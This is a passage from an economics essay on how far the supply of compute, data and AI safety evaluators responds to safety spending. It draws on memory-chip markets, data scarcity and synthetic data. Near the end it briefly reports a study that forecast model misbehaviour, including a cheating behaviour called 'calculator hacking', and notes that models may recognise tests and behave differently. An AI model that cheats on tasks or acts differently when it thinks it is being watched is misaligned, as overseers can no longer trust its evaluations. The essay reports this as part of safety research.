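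A rapid increase in funding can also leave a field worse prepared for the years after it. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) looked at the US National Institutes of Health. Its budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, though a coalition in Congress had wanted to spread the doubling over ten years, and then stayed roughly flat in nominal terms. Freeman and Van Reenen say the surge and the slowdown after it caused substantial problems in the market for biomedical researchers. They recommend smooth increases, with temporary funding to protect research when budgets change quickly.

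When spending grows more slowly, supply has more time to respond, so more of the money buys additional work and less goes to higher pay. In the illustration for evaluators, 10 percent more money buys 3.3 percent more evaluation at an elasticity of 0.2 and 6 percent more at 1. But a funder that expects dangerous systems within two years may reasonably spend quickly and accept less evaluation for its money, since evaluators who finish training in year five will be too late to test those systems.

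### The work that gives way

Whether displacement is wasteful depends on how the input would otherwise have been used. Jenkins and colleagues value new supply at what it costs to produce and displaced supply at what other buyers were willing to pay for it. They also count effects on everyone else. For instance, if a project causes a polluting producer to make less, the cleaner air is one of the project's benefits.

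Capability work may be like the polluting producer if it makes dangerous systems more likely. In the illustrative race with θ = 1 and the original prize, each developer starts with 3.9 units of safety compute and 0.94 units of capability compute. Giving each developer another 0.1 units of safety compute from new supply lowers the risk of disaster from 19.4 to 19.0 percent. Moving the 0.1 units from capability work instead lowers it to 17.3 percent. Both results assume that developers do not readjust afterwards. Without a safety tax, moving compute from capability work would reduce risk no more than new supply does, because slower progress does not make systems safer in that version of the model.

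Extra compute for safety may come from the share used to serve customers rather than from capability work. In Gan's race model, if a rule raises safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, developers also raise capability's share from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves none for customers. Better safety knowledge reduces the danger ahead, so a month of delay would remove less of it, and developers have less reason to hold back.

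The rule still helps, but less than it would if developers did not respond. Gan finds that it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. If capability research had stayed at 50 percent, Gan's equations would give about 46 percent, a figure Gan does not report. Developers' faster progress therefore cancels about a quarter of the improvement. If, alongside the higher safety share, developers chose a common limit on capability research for their joint benefit, the probability would be 4.1 percent.

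The response is so large partly because serving customers has no value in Gan's payoffs. A real developer that stopped serving customers would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, so it would probably keep a good part of its compute for customers. If a rule reserved a quarter of compute for safety, more of that quarter would then have to come from capability research.

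## How far the supply of compute responds

In the illustrative race, a bigger prize makes disaster more likely if the supply elasticity of compute is below about 0.38 and less likely if it is above that. The 2026 hardware market gives some idea of the actual elasticity, because demand surged and companies reported some of their prices and output.

When buyers want more and suppliers' costs have not changed, price and quantity both move up along the supply curve, and comparing the two movements gives the elasticity. For large changes it is best to use logarithms, as the constant-elasticity formula in the first section implies:

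ε = ln(*Q*₁/*Q*₀) ÷ ln(*P*₁/*P*₀).

Comparing the growth in output with the rise in price during a surge in demand usually overstates how far supply responds to price. Some of the extra output comes from factories that suppliers started before the surge and would have opened anyway. Recorded prices may also understate the rise, since long contracts often cap prices and some sellers ration customers instead of charging all they could.

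### Spending, price and quantity

Most headline figures for AI hardware measure spending, which is price multiplied by quantity. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $730 billion for 2026, 78 percent more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025. These figures come from *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a review of 42 companies' disclosures by SEC-API.io, which sells access to company filings. The increase is consistent with any supply elasticity from zero to infinity, depending on how much of it goes to higher prices.

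| If prices rose by | Quantity rose by | Implied supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | Infinite |
| 10% | 62% | 5.0 |
| 30% | 37% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 11% | 0.2 |
| 78% | 0% | 0 |

Changes to these plans are just as hard to interpret. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) puts the four companies' combined plans at more than $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said higher memory costs were pushing the number up. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because capacity it had ordered from other companies was late. So part of Amazon's increase covers higher prices rather than more hardware, and Microsoft's cut does not mean it wanted less capacity.

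Forecasts from the market research firm TrendForce make the problem look worse still. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the major cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, with memory's share growing from 47 percent in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027. For every $100 these companies spent in 2025, they would spend $93 on memory and $105 on everything else in 2026, then $202 on memory and $95 on everything else in 2027. On these forecasts, memory accounts for all of the 2027 increase, and much of that comes from higher prices per chip.

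### Wafers and packaging

An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. Manufacturers cut logic dies from silicon wafers, then join them to the memory in a step called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates both the production of the most advanced wafers and the main packaging process, CoWoS.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity (CoWoS) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip output that year. Chip designers that needed more logic dies could outbid phone makers for them, but packaging had hardly any other buyers to outbid.

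The formula for the supply elasticity facing a single developer also applies to a group of buyers. Suppose that total supply is fixed and that other users cut back by 1 percent when the price rises by 1 percent. A group that buys 12 percent of the total then faces an elasticity of 7.3, while a group that buys 90 percent faces one of 0.1.

The supply of wafers has since become much tighter. All the main AI chip families are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expect AI to take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. On the same assumptions, the supply elasticity that AI buyers face would drop from about 0.7 to 0.2 in a year, simply because there would be fewer phone and laptop chips left to displace. If TSMC moved a quarter of its N3 smartphone wafers to AI in 2026, it could make about 0.7 million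 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, provided there was enough memory and packaging.

TSMC cannot quickly make more of these wafers because it has run out of clean-room space, the dust-free factory floor that chipmaking requires. Chiam and colleagues expect it to fall short of demand for two years. TSMC was also slow to react to the AI building boom, which began in late 2022, and its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Once a clean room is ready, the machines to fill it take another 12 to 24 months to arrive, compared with about six before the surge, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*.

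Packaging has grown much faster. Epoch AI puts CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Sources disagree on whether capacity is still short. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that the shortage was easing, partly because TSMC sees no point in packaging lines for wafers it cannot make, and partly because other firms can do some of the work. In July TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. The SEC-API.io review forecasts that the shortage will end during 2027. Without packaging prices, we cannot calculate an elasticity from these volumes.

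Making a chip takes time even when a factory has spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies enter production about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and that packaging happens about eight weeks before it ships. A wafer ordered today therefore adds nothing to the supply of chips that ship this quarter.

### Memory

Memory is the only layer with usable figures for both price and volume. Micron, the largest American memory maker, raised its prices by about 60 percent in the quarter it reported in June 2026, while the volume it sold grew by a low single-digit percentage. If volume grew by 3 percent, the elasticity over that quarter was about 0.06.

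The estimated elasticity is similarly low over a full year. Micron's revenue in the quarter to 3 September was $54.23 billion, compared with $11.32 billion a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). If, for illustration, Micron shipped 20 percent more memory than a year before, its average price must have roughly quadrupled, which gives an elasticity of 0.13. The elasticity would be 0.06 if shipments rose by 10 percent and 0.20 if they rose by 30 percent. It is low in all three cases because the price rose so much.

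The South Korean company SK hynix looks more responsive. TrendForce estimates that its revenue from DRAM, the standard type of working memory, rose by 43.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that its DRAM prices rose by a percentage in the high twenties. If prices rose by 28 percent, volume rose by 12 percent, which implies an elasticity of 0.46.

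However, SK hynix was also bringing a new plant into full production, and it must have started building that plant well beforehand. Hardwareluxx reports that the company expects DRAM volume to grow by another 25 percent in the fourth quarter, when TrendForce expects prices across the industry to rise by 10 to 15 percent. Taken at face value, those figures give a supply elasticity of around 2, but that estimate mostly depends on when the plant opened.

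Combining price and revenue data from different sources can even give the supply response the wrong sign. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports that contract prices rose by about 40 percent in the third quarter. The industry's DRAM revenue rose by 24.5 percent, which would mean that shipments fell by 11 percent. The price series probably covers a narrower set of products than the revenue data.

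#### Price caps and new factories

Long contracts hide part of the scarcity. Nearly half of DRAM purchases now have a price ceiling, according to TrendForce. SK hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity in contracts that keep prices within an agreed range. Its managers told investors that customers want more than twice what it can supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Some of those customers would presumably pay above the ceiling for more, so the recorded price is lower than what the last unit is worth to them.

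SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, because the newest processes are difficult and plants take a long time to build. SK hynix benefits when its customers expect a shortage, but deposits and five-year contracts with 14 large customers give the forecast some backing. Micron's plans also support the claim that plants take a long time to build. In 2026 it raised its planned spending, and most of the increase is for construction that will add clean-room space in late 2028 and beyond. SK hynix also says that each new factory may add less memory than before, because HBM takes more resources and each new process raises output by less.

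TrendForce expects DRAM price increases to slow to between 5 and 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027 and to no more than 5 percent in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The slowdown is weak evidence that supply is catching up, because makers of phones and personal computers are close to the most they can pay and the price ceilings are taking effect.

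#### Taking memory from phones, or using less of it

AI buyers can get more memory without new factories by taking supply that would otherwise go to other users. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that Micron's client business, which serves consumer devices, was its only unit to ship less memory in the latest quarter.

Diverting memory from consumer devices can increase the supply of HBM only to a limited extent. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent fall in consumer device shipments would free DRAM equal to nearly 80 percent of this year's HBM demand. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity for the same amount of memory, so the freed wafers would make only about 27 percent more HBM. They expect shipments to fall by 10 to 15 percent.

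Chip designers can also put less memory in each chip. IT之家 reports that Nvidia is considering memory stacks with eight layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply of memory could serve 50 percent more chips. Those chips would be worse at jobs that need a lot of memory, so total compute would rise by less than 50 percent. Even so, the supply of compute can respond more than the supply of its scarcest part.

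### Data centres and power

Chips also need a building and electricity. Digital Realty, a data-centre landlord, renewed leases at 25.4 percent above the old rents in the second quarter of 2026, up from 5.0 percent a quarter earlier. Only about 1 percent of North American data-centre space is vacant. Landlords can increase supply a little by delivering space sooner. Equinix moved more than 7,000 server cabinets from its 2027 schedule into 2026.

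Companies have ordered a large amount of new data-centre space, but most of it has not been built yet. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has 1.5 gigawatts of capacity running and 4.2 gigawatts under contract. Oracle plans to add seven gigawatts over the next few years, which would take it above ten by the end of its 2028 fiscal year, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Companies may not get their planned capacity on time, as Microsoft's late deliveries show.

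Electricity supply takes the longest to expand. In the SEC-API.io review, the median time from requesting a grid connection to starting operation is 61 months. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available when needed. Its latest auction reached the maximum price allowed and still fell 6,623 megawatts short. This doesn't establish that the elasticity is zero, because the cap kept the price from rising further and nobody knows how much more capacity a higher price would have attracted.

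A developer can avoid the wait for the grid by generating its own electricity. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, charged 20 percent more for orders in the first half of 2026 than in the last quarter of 2025. The company is mostly sold out through 2030, so a developer that wants a turbine sooner would have to take another customer's place. Only about a fifth of the orders come from data centres, so there are many other customers to outbid.

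The table puts the layers side by side. For wafers and packaging it uses the figures from Chiam and colleagues and Epoch AI.

| Layer | Latest price change | Latest volume change | Time to add capacity | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | – | N3 lines running at over 100% of nominal capacity | About 2 years | – |
| Advanced packaging | – | Capacity up about 87% during 2025 | Shortage may end in 2027 | – |
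| Memory | +60% in a quarter (Micron) | Low single digits | 2 years or more | About 0.06 over a quarter, 0.06–0.20 over a year |
| Data centres | Renewed leases +25% | Mostly on order | Depends on power | – |
| Grid power | At the auction's ceiling | 6,623 MW short | About 5 years | Hidden by the price cap |

### From components to compute

Buyers need these parts together, so the scarcest one has a large effect on the whole. If a unit of compute takes fixed amounts of each part, a 1 percent larger total needs 1 percent more of every part, and the price of part *i* must rise by 1/εᵢ percent. Adding these increases up, with *s*ᵢ as each part's share of the total cost, gives

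1/ε = Σ *s*ᵢ/εᵢ.

Suppose, for illustration, that memory makes up half the cost of compute and has a supply elasticity of 0.13. The elasticity of compute would then be only 0.26 even if developers could buy everything else in any amount at a constant price, and 0.23 if everything else had an elasticity of 1. A good estimate for the scarcest part therefore matters much more than good estimates for the others. Smaller memory stacks would raise these figures.

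Chip rental prices are the clearest measure of the price of compute itself. The price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, has risen about 38 percent since a low in October 2025, and CoreWeave raised its list prices by 25 percent in July 2026. Chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age, so rising rents for an old chip are a strong sign that supply has not kept up with demand.

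Nvidia's own prices are a much poorer guide. It has told customers to expect increases of more than 15 percent on its main systems from the start of 2027. It also expects revenue to grow by about 70 percent in its 2028 fiscal year, which covers most of 2027, and says this is the most it can supply, although demand is growing by around 100 percent. If prices rose by 15 percent, that revenue growth would imply a 48 percent increase in volume, and the formula would give an elasticity of 2.8. That is far too high, because Nvidia would still be turning customers away at those prices and had already ordered many of the parts. Its binding commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter.

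### The longer record, and one developer's purchases

Supply looks much less restricted over the past few years. CoWoS capacity grew between four and six times in the two years to the end of 2025. AI chips use nearly all of this capacity, so it is a fair guide to how much AI hardware manufacturers could finish, and each newer chip also does more calculations. But H100 rental prices fell during part of that period, so better technology and earlier investment must have contributed to the growth, as well as higher prices. The growth shows that the total supply of compute is far from fixed over several years, but it does not give an elasticity.

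Anthropic's purchases grew faster than the industry's packaging capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports, from the company's registration statement, that its quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose 300 percent in the year to June 2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion. This growth shows how much one buyer can obtain, but it doesn't measure how much the industry can supply.

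A smaller buyer may also have to pay more. The SEC-API.io review reports that Anthropic will pay the data-centre company TeraWulf about $2.37 million a year per megawatt, while Amazon pays about $1.22 million for similar leases. Some of the difference reflects the risk that Anthropic, which has no credit rating, will fail to pay. But a developer's bill can still grow faster than its compute.

### How much other users give up

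The displacement formula also depends on how much other users cut back. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary estimates of just above one for the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models.

These estimates measure the response to the price of using a model, and compute is only part of that price. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15 percent of its revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. If compute became 10 percent more expensive and Anthropic passed on only the extra cost, its customers would pay about 1.5 percent more and use its models about 1.5 percent less. Their demand for compute would have an elasticity of 0.15. With a supply elasticity of 0.25, displacement would be 38 percent, rather than the 80 percent implied by an elasticity of 1 for other users.

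The lower figure probably understates displacement. A developer without enough chips to serve all its customers can charge more or limit use, and its use of compute for capability research may be more sensitive to price than customer demand is. In the illustrative race, capability compute falls by about 1 percent when the price rises by 1 percent.

### A quarter, two years and five years

The next table gives rough ranges for the whole industry's supply. They are judgements based on the evidence above, not published estimates.

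| Horizon | Supply elasticity of compute | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0 to 0.1 | Chips take about 16 weeks to make; Micron's volume barely rose |
| Two years | 0.1 to 0.5 | Memory grows, but most new clean rooms open later |
| Five years | Probably above 0.5, with no clear upper limit | Factories can open, but power may hold them back |

Over a quarter, fixed supply is a good approximation, though a developer can still run its own chips for more hours.

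The two-year range is based mainly on data for memory. SK hynix expects the industry's DRAM supply to grow by about 25 percent in 2027. If shipments also grew by 20 percent in the year before, they would be 50 percent higher after two years. Micron's fourfold price increase and TrendForce's forecasts imply that prices would be about five times as high, so the elasticity would be 0.25. But memory output also grows in ordinary years. If it would have grown by 15 percent a year anyway, higher prices would account for only about 13 percent more memory, and the elasticity would fall to 0.08. Because memory is only about half the cost of compute, the elasticities for compute could be up to twice as high.

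That is lower than the 0.67 that *GATE*'s assumed adjustment costs imply over two years, though the two estimates agree closely over three months. The range also includes 0.38, the break-even value in the illustrative race, so the evidence does not show whether a bigger prize would make even that simple race safer within two years.

Over a five-year horizon, most of the evidence concerns constraints that could stop supply from responding. Clean rooms planned now can open within that time, but a new request for a grid connection would typically take just over five years. SK hynix forecasts a shortage through 2030, but this does not show how strongly supply will respond, because supply can respond strongly and still fall short if demand grows faster.

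How much suppliers expand depends largely on whether they expect the boom to last. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that the four cloud companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. It also cites a Bank of America survey in which 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. A memory maker that fears such cuts will build less, however high prices are today, unless its customers commit to keep buying. SK hynix's contracts run for up to five years, and some customers want even longer ones, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026).

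## How far the supply of data responds

Economists call data nonrival because, unlike a chip, it can serve any number of users at once. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) models firms that each learn from their own customers' data and from a shared bundle of other firms' data.

The rule that safety and capability work add up to a fixed total, *S* + *C* = *X*, therefore fails for data that helps both. Each use gets the whole amount, *D*, so *S* = *C* = *D*. A developer that pays *r* per unit buys data until

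∂*V*/∂*S* + ∂*V*/∂*C* = *r*.

The two values add up because one purchase of data serves both uses. In an earlier illustration, safety compute brought a developer a benefit of 4√*S*, capability compute brought 20√*C*, and each unit cost 1. The table compares that case with one in which the same data brings both benefits.

| | Compute for safety | Compute for capability | Data for both |
|---|---|---|---|
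| Original benefits | 4 | 100 | 144 |
| Customers value safety twice as much | 16 | 100 | 196 |

If the developer had a fixed 104 units of data, safety and capability work could both use all 104. Displacement would be zero, and using the data for safety would have no opportunity cost.

The drawback is that data bought for safety also helps capability. In the second row, capability work gets 36 percent more data, even though nobody values capability more. If data entered Jensen and colleagues' equations in the same way as compute, doubling the data would have the same effect as doubling both amounts of compute. The system would become safer only if the safety tax, θ, were below α/β.

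Some data helps only one kind of work. Developers then have to divide the effort of making or collecting it, as they divide compute.

### Why data can still be scarce

The owner of a data set can stop others from using it, often more easily than it can protect an idea. In Jones and Tonetti's model, selling data makes a firm more likely to be replaced by a competitor. This risk rises with the square of the share sold, so selling half the data carries a quarter of the risk of selling all of it. Firms therefore share less data than would be best for society.

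The Center for Growth and Opportunity objects that such conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. These definitions matter in a race between developers. If a data set improves every developer's performance by the same percentage, nobody's chance of winning changes, so a developer has good reason to pay for exclusive use. Data that only makes systems safer keeps its value when rivals have it too, and may even be worth more, because a rival's disaster could hurt everyone.

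Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that exclusive deals for training tasks cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If a vendor can charge one buyer $5,000 or several buyers $1,000 each, an exclusive deal makes financial sense only if the vendor expects no more than five buyers. The premium suggests that vendors could often sell the same task several times.

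Privacy law also limits sharing. Jones and Tonetti warn that if a government sharply restricts firms' use of consumer data, the loss from unused data may exceed the gain in privacy. They prefer to let consumers own their data and sell it to many firms. However, their model covers ordinary goods, whereas an AI developer's data may be dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Public human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024), a much-cited paper, estimated that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens of public text, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. A token is about 0.8 English words. Only 10 to 40 percent of the text was good enough for training after duplicates were removed, but training on it repeatedly could be equivalent to having three to five times as much text. These adjustments gave an effective stock of around 400 trillion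 tokens, though a June 2024 summary by Villalobos and colleagues gives 300 trillion.

The largest training sets then had around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, while the stock was growing 0 to 10 percent a year. At that pace, 10 trillion tokens becomes 400 trillion in just over four years. The full projection was that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year. If developers trained smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, the stock would run out about a year earlier. A stock twice as large would have lasted only nine or ten months longer.

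Higher prices could do little to increase the stock of human-written text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words in a year, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The big cloud companies now plan capital spending on that scale, but the new text would add only about 17 percent to the indexed web.

Far more text exists in private. Social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues think using this text could delay a shortage by about a year and a half, but they warn that training on it would gravely violate users' privacy and probably lead to legal challenges. Competing companies own different parts of it, so no developer is likely to get it all.

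*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) confirms the gap between text and compute, reporting that web text grows by about 3 percent a year while compute for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, grows fourfold. The best amount of text for a given amount of compute rises roughly with the square root of compute, so it doubles each year. After three years a developer would want eight times as much text, but the web would have only about 9 percent more.

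Developers can get more from the text they have. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains shrink quickly. The estimate of the effective stock already includes much of this benefit. *Pre-training under infinite compute* discourages memorisation more strongly and combines several separately trained models, which together needed 5.17 times less data than the standard method. An improvement that large would cover a little over two years of doubling, but only once, and the experiments started from only 200 million tokens.

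*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) finds that frontier pre-training is becoming limited by data rather than compute, but calls human text "underutilized rather than exhausted". An economic model can treat the amount of public text over time as nearly given, because paying more for text does little to increase it. Compute and research can still make that text more useful.

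### Data made to order

Developers can also pay for data that would not otherwise exist. They pay experts to write difficult questions and grade a model's answers, and specialist firms to build training environments, such as copies of websites in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the result. A higher fee for licensing existing archives may persuade more owners to sell, but it doesn't create new data.

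Barber and Denain's contacts put the usual price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software work. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, estimates that developers also spend around $2,400 on compute to use each one. On that estimate, a $1,000 task costs $3,400 with compute included, and doubling the task's price raises the total by only 29 percent, so higher prices may not reduce demand much. Mechanize predicts in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers will spend more per task to get better ones, though as a seller it would benefit if they did.

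The suppliers have grown quickly. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to train models, was paying them more than $1.5 million a day in February 2026 (Мінфін, *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях*, 2026) and more than $4 million a day a few months later (Dagens PS, *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91 percent of it from model developers (茄子, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, 2026).

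It is unclear whether hourly pay rose, because the earlier figures are maximums and the later one is an average. In February, Мінфін reported pay of up to $100 an hour, but *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reported up to hundreds of dollars. Mercor's site later gave an average of $111.

The payments allow a rough check. If hourly pay stayed the same, experts worked about 2.7 times as many hours. The supply elasticity would be below 1 only if hourly pay rose by more than 63 percent within those months, and none of these reports mentions such a jump. The supply of experts to Mercor therefore seems fairly responsive to pay.

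That does not show how elastic supply is across the whole industry, because Mercor can hire people who would have worked for its rivals. It may also have gained customers from Scale AI, once one of the largest data suppliers, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta has since absorbed most of Scale AI. Neither the reports on Mercor nor Barber and Denain's interviews give an estimate of the industry's elasticity.

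Developers may also pay more without the experts earning more. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27 percent last year to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If experts' pay is its only direct cost, the price it charges customers for an hour of work that pays the expert $100 would have risen 9 percent, from $137 to $149.

Managing experts and checking their work may limit the supply of data more than the number of experts does. One founder told Barber and Denain that both are harder than finding experts, although Mercor's chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that developers in China have begun testing whether purchased data improves their models and have blacklisted suppliers of messy data. The supply of usable tasks probably responds less to price than the supply of experts' hours does.

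### Synthetic data

Developers can turn compute into data by having one model write text, rephrase documents or solve problems, and then training another model on the results. The supply of this synthetic data can grow as fast as developers can find compute to generate it, so limits on chips also limit the data. Generating it leaves less compute for other uses.

For ordinary text, this displacement can be small. Training a model takes about six calculations per token for each parameter (a number that training adjusts), while generating text takes about two. If a model with 8 billion parameters generates text to train one with 400 billion, generating the text adds less than 1 percent to the compute for training on it. If the two models are the same size, it adds a third.

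Smaller models may be good enough to generate training text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, and found that larger generator models did not necessarily produce better training text than those with about 8 billion parameters.

Quality is a more serious limit on synthetic text. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, when the data sets were large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same accuracy in predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on invented textbooks was worse. Synthetic text can increase the total amount of text by at most half if it is limited to a third of the mixture, and can at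 most triple the total if the limit is two thirds.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models can use a larger share of synthetic data. Kang and colleagues found that training on a high share of rephrased text worked slightly less well as models grew. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), which tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, instead found that the safe share rises with model size. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models, so the question remains open.

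In theory, training on synthetic data can also make models worse, a problem called model collapse. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes earlier work on a strong form, in which even a small share of synthetic data leaves errors that no amount of further data can remove. Kang and colleagues saw the predicted pattern with synthetic textbooks but not with rephrased documents.

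Newer methods of generating training data stay closer to human text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* trains one model to write text that is faithful to its source and contains material that the model being pretrained has not yet learned. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) adds generated reasoning to existing documents. With 10 billion tokens of original text, a model trained on the expanded documents kept improving, especially in mathematics, while a model trained on the originals four times levelled off.

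Synthetic data may help capability work more than safety work. Villalobos and colleagues note that it works well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answer. It is much harder to check automatically whether a model's reply is honest or harmful, so the same compute may produce less useful data for safety.

### Data that safety work needs

Safety work also needs records of how models behave with real users, including rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency later changed by at least half, this method predicted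 the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts.

The method still made large errors. For one kind of cheating, "calculator hacking", it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real product.

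Detecting rare behaviour requires very large samples. If a model misbehaves in three of every 100,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 100,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. OpenAI gets this many conversations as a by-product of serving customers, much as each purchase in Jones and Tonetti's model creates a unit of data. The number of logs therefore grows with the number of users rather than with the safety budget.

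Invented examples are an imperfect replacement for real logs because models may recognise them as tests and behave differently. Checking whether they do also requires real logs. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during ordinary use.

Outsiders have much less data. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public set of conversations, and got weaker but still informative forecasts. Even within OpenAI, they used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve models, and they excluded temporary chats and conversations from business customers.

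Some private logs are for sale. 硅星人 reports that Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of a user's actions and around 10,000 yuan for a full recording of someone at work. At the price for action records, 100,000 of them would cost 100 to 300 million yuan, or roughly $15 million to $44 million. But the sellers run their own applications, so they cannot supply a frontier developer's internal logs. Only that developer can, and it may refuse any price a safety researcher could pay.

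Incident records are also hard to get. The public AI Incident Database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), so it can easily miss failures inside a company. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, but CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. Even legislators may receive redacted versions.

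The office must send the legislature its first annual report by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The public will get anonymised summaries, according to the National Law Review. These may help researchers count incidents, but explaining an incident requires much more information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep records of training, evaluations and changes to each model and share them with investigators on request. For severe incidents, investigators may also need access to the model.

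Data is nonrival, so a developer can share such records without losing them, and keeping them secret can leave the overall risk higher than it needs to be. In the earlier example, five developers each have odds of safety of nine to one, and the overall risk is 41 percent. If one developer learns from an incident and improves its odds to ten to one, the risk falls by 0.6 percentage points. If it shares the lesson and all five improve equally, the risk falls by 3 points.

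The developer may still refuse, because the same records could expose it to lawsuits or show rivals how its system works. A larger research grant does not remove either risk. Legal protection for developers that share records, or a secure place for investigators to study them, might make more data available at little cost. None of these studies estimates how much more developers would share in return for payment or protection, so economists have no measured elasticity to put into a model.

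## How far the supply of evaluators responds

An independent evaluation of a frontier model needs skilled people, suitable test tasks and access to the model. People and access limit how many evaluations can happen. If each evaluation uses *l* working days of evaluators' time and *a* days of access, the number in a given period is at most

*K* = min(*L*/*l*, *A*/*a*),

where *L* is all the time evaluators have and *A* is all the access developers give. Higher pay may raise *L*, but it does nothing for *K* if access runs out first.

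Test tasks are a form of data, so evaluators can reuse them on many models, at least until the tasks leak into training data. A shortage of tasks therefore limits what evaluators can learn more than how many evaluations they can run.

### Access to models

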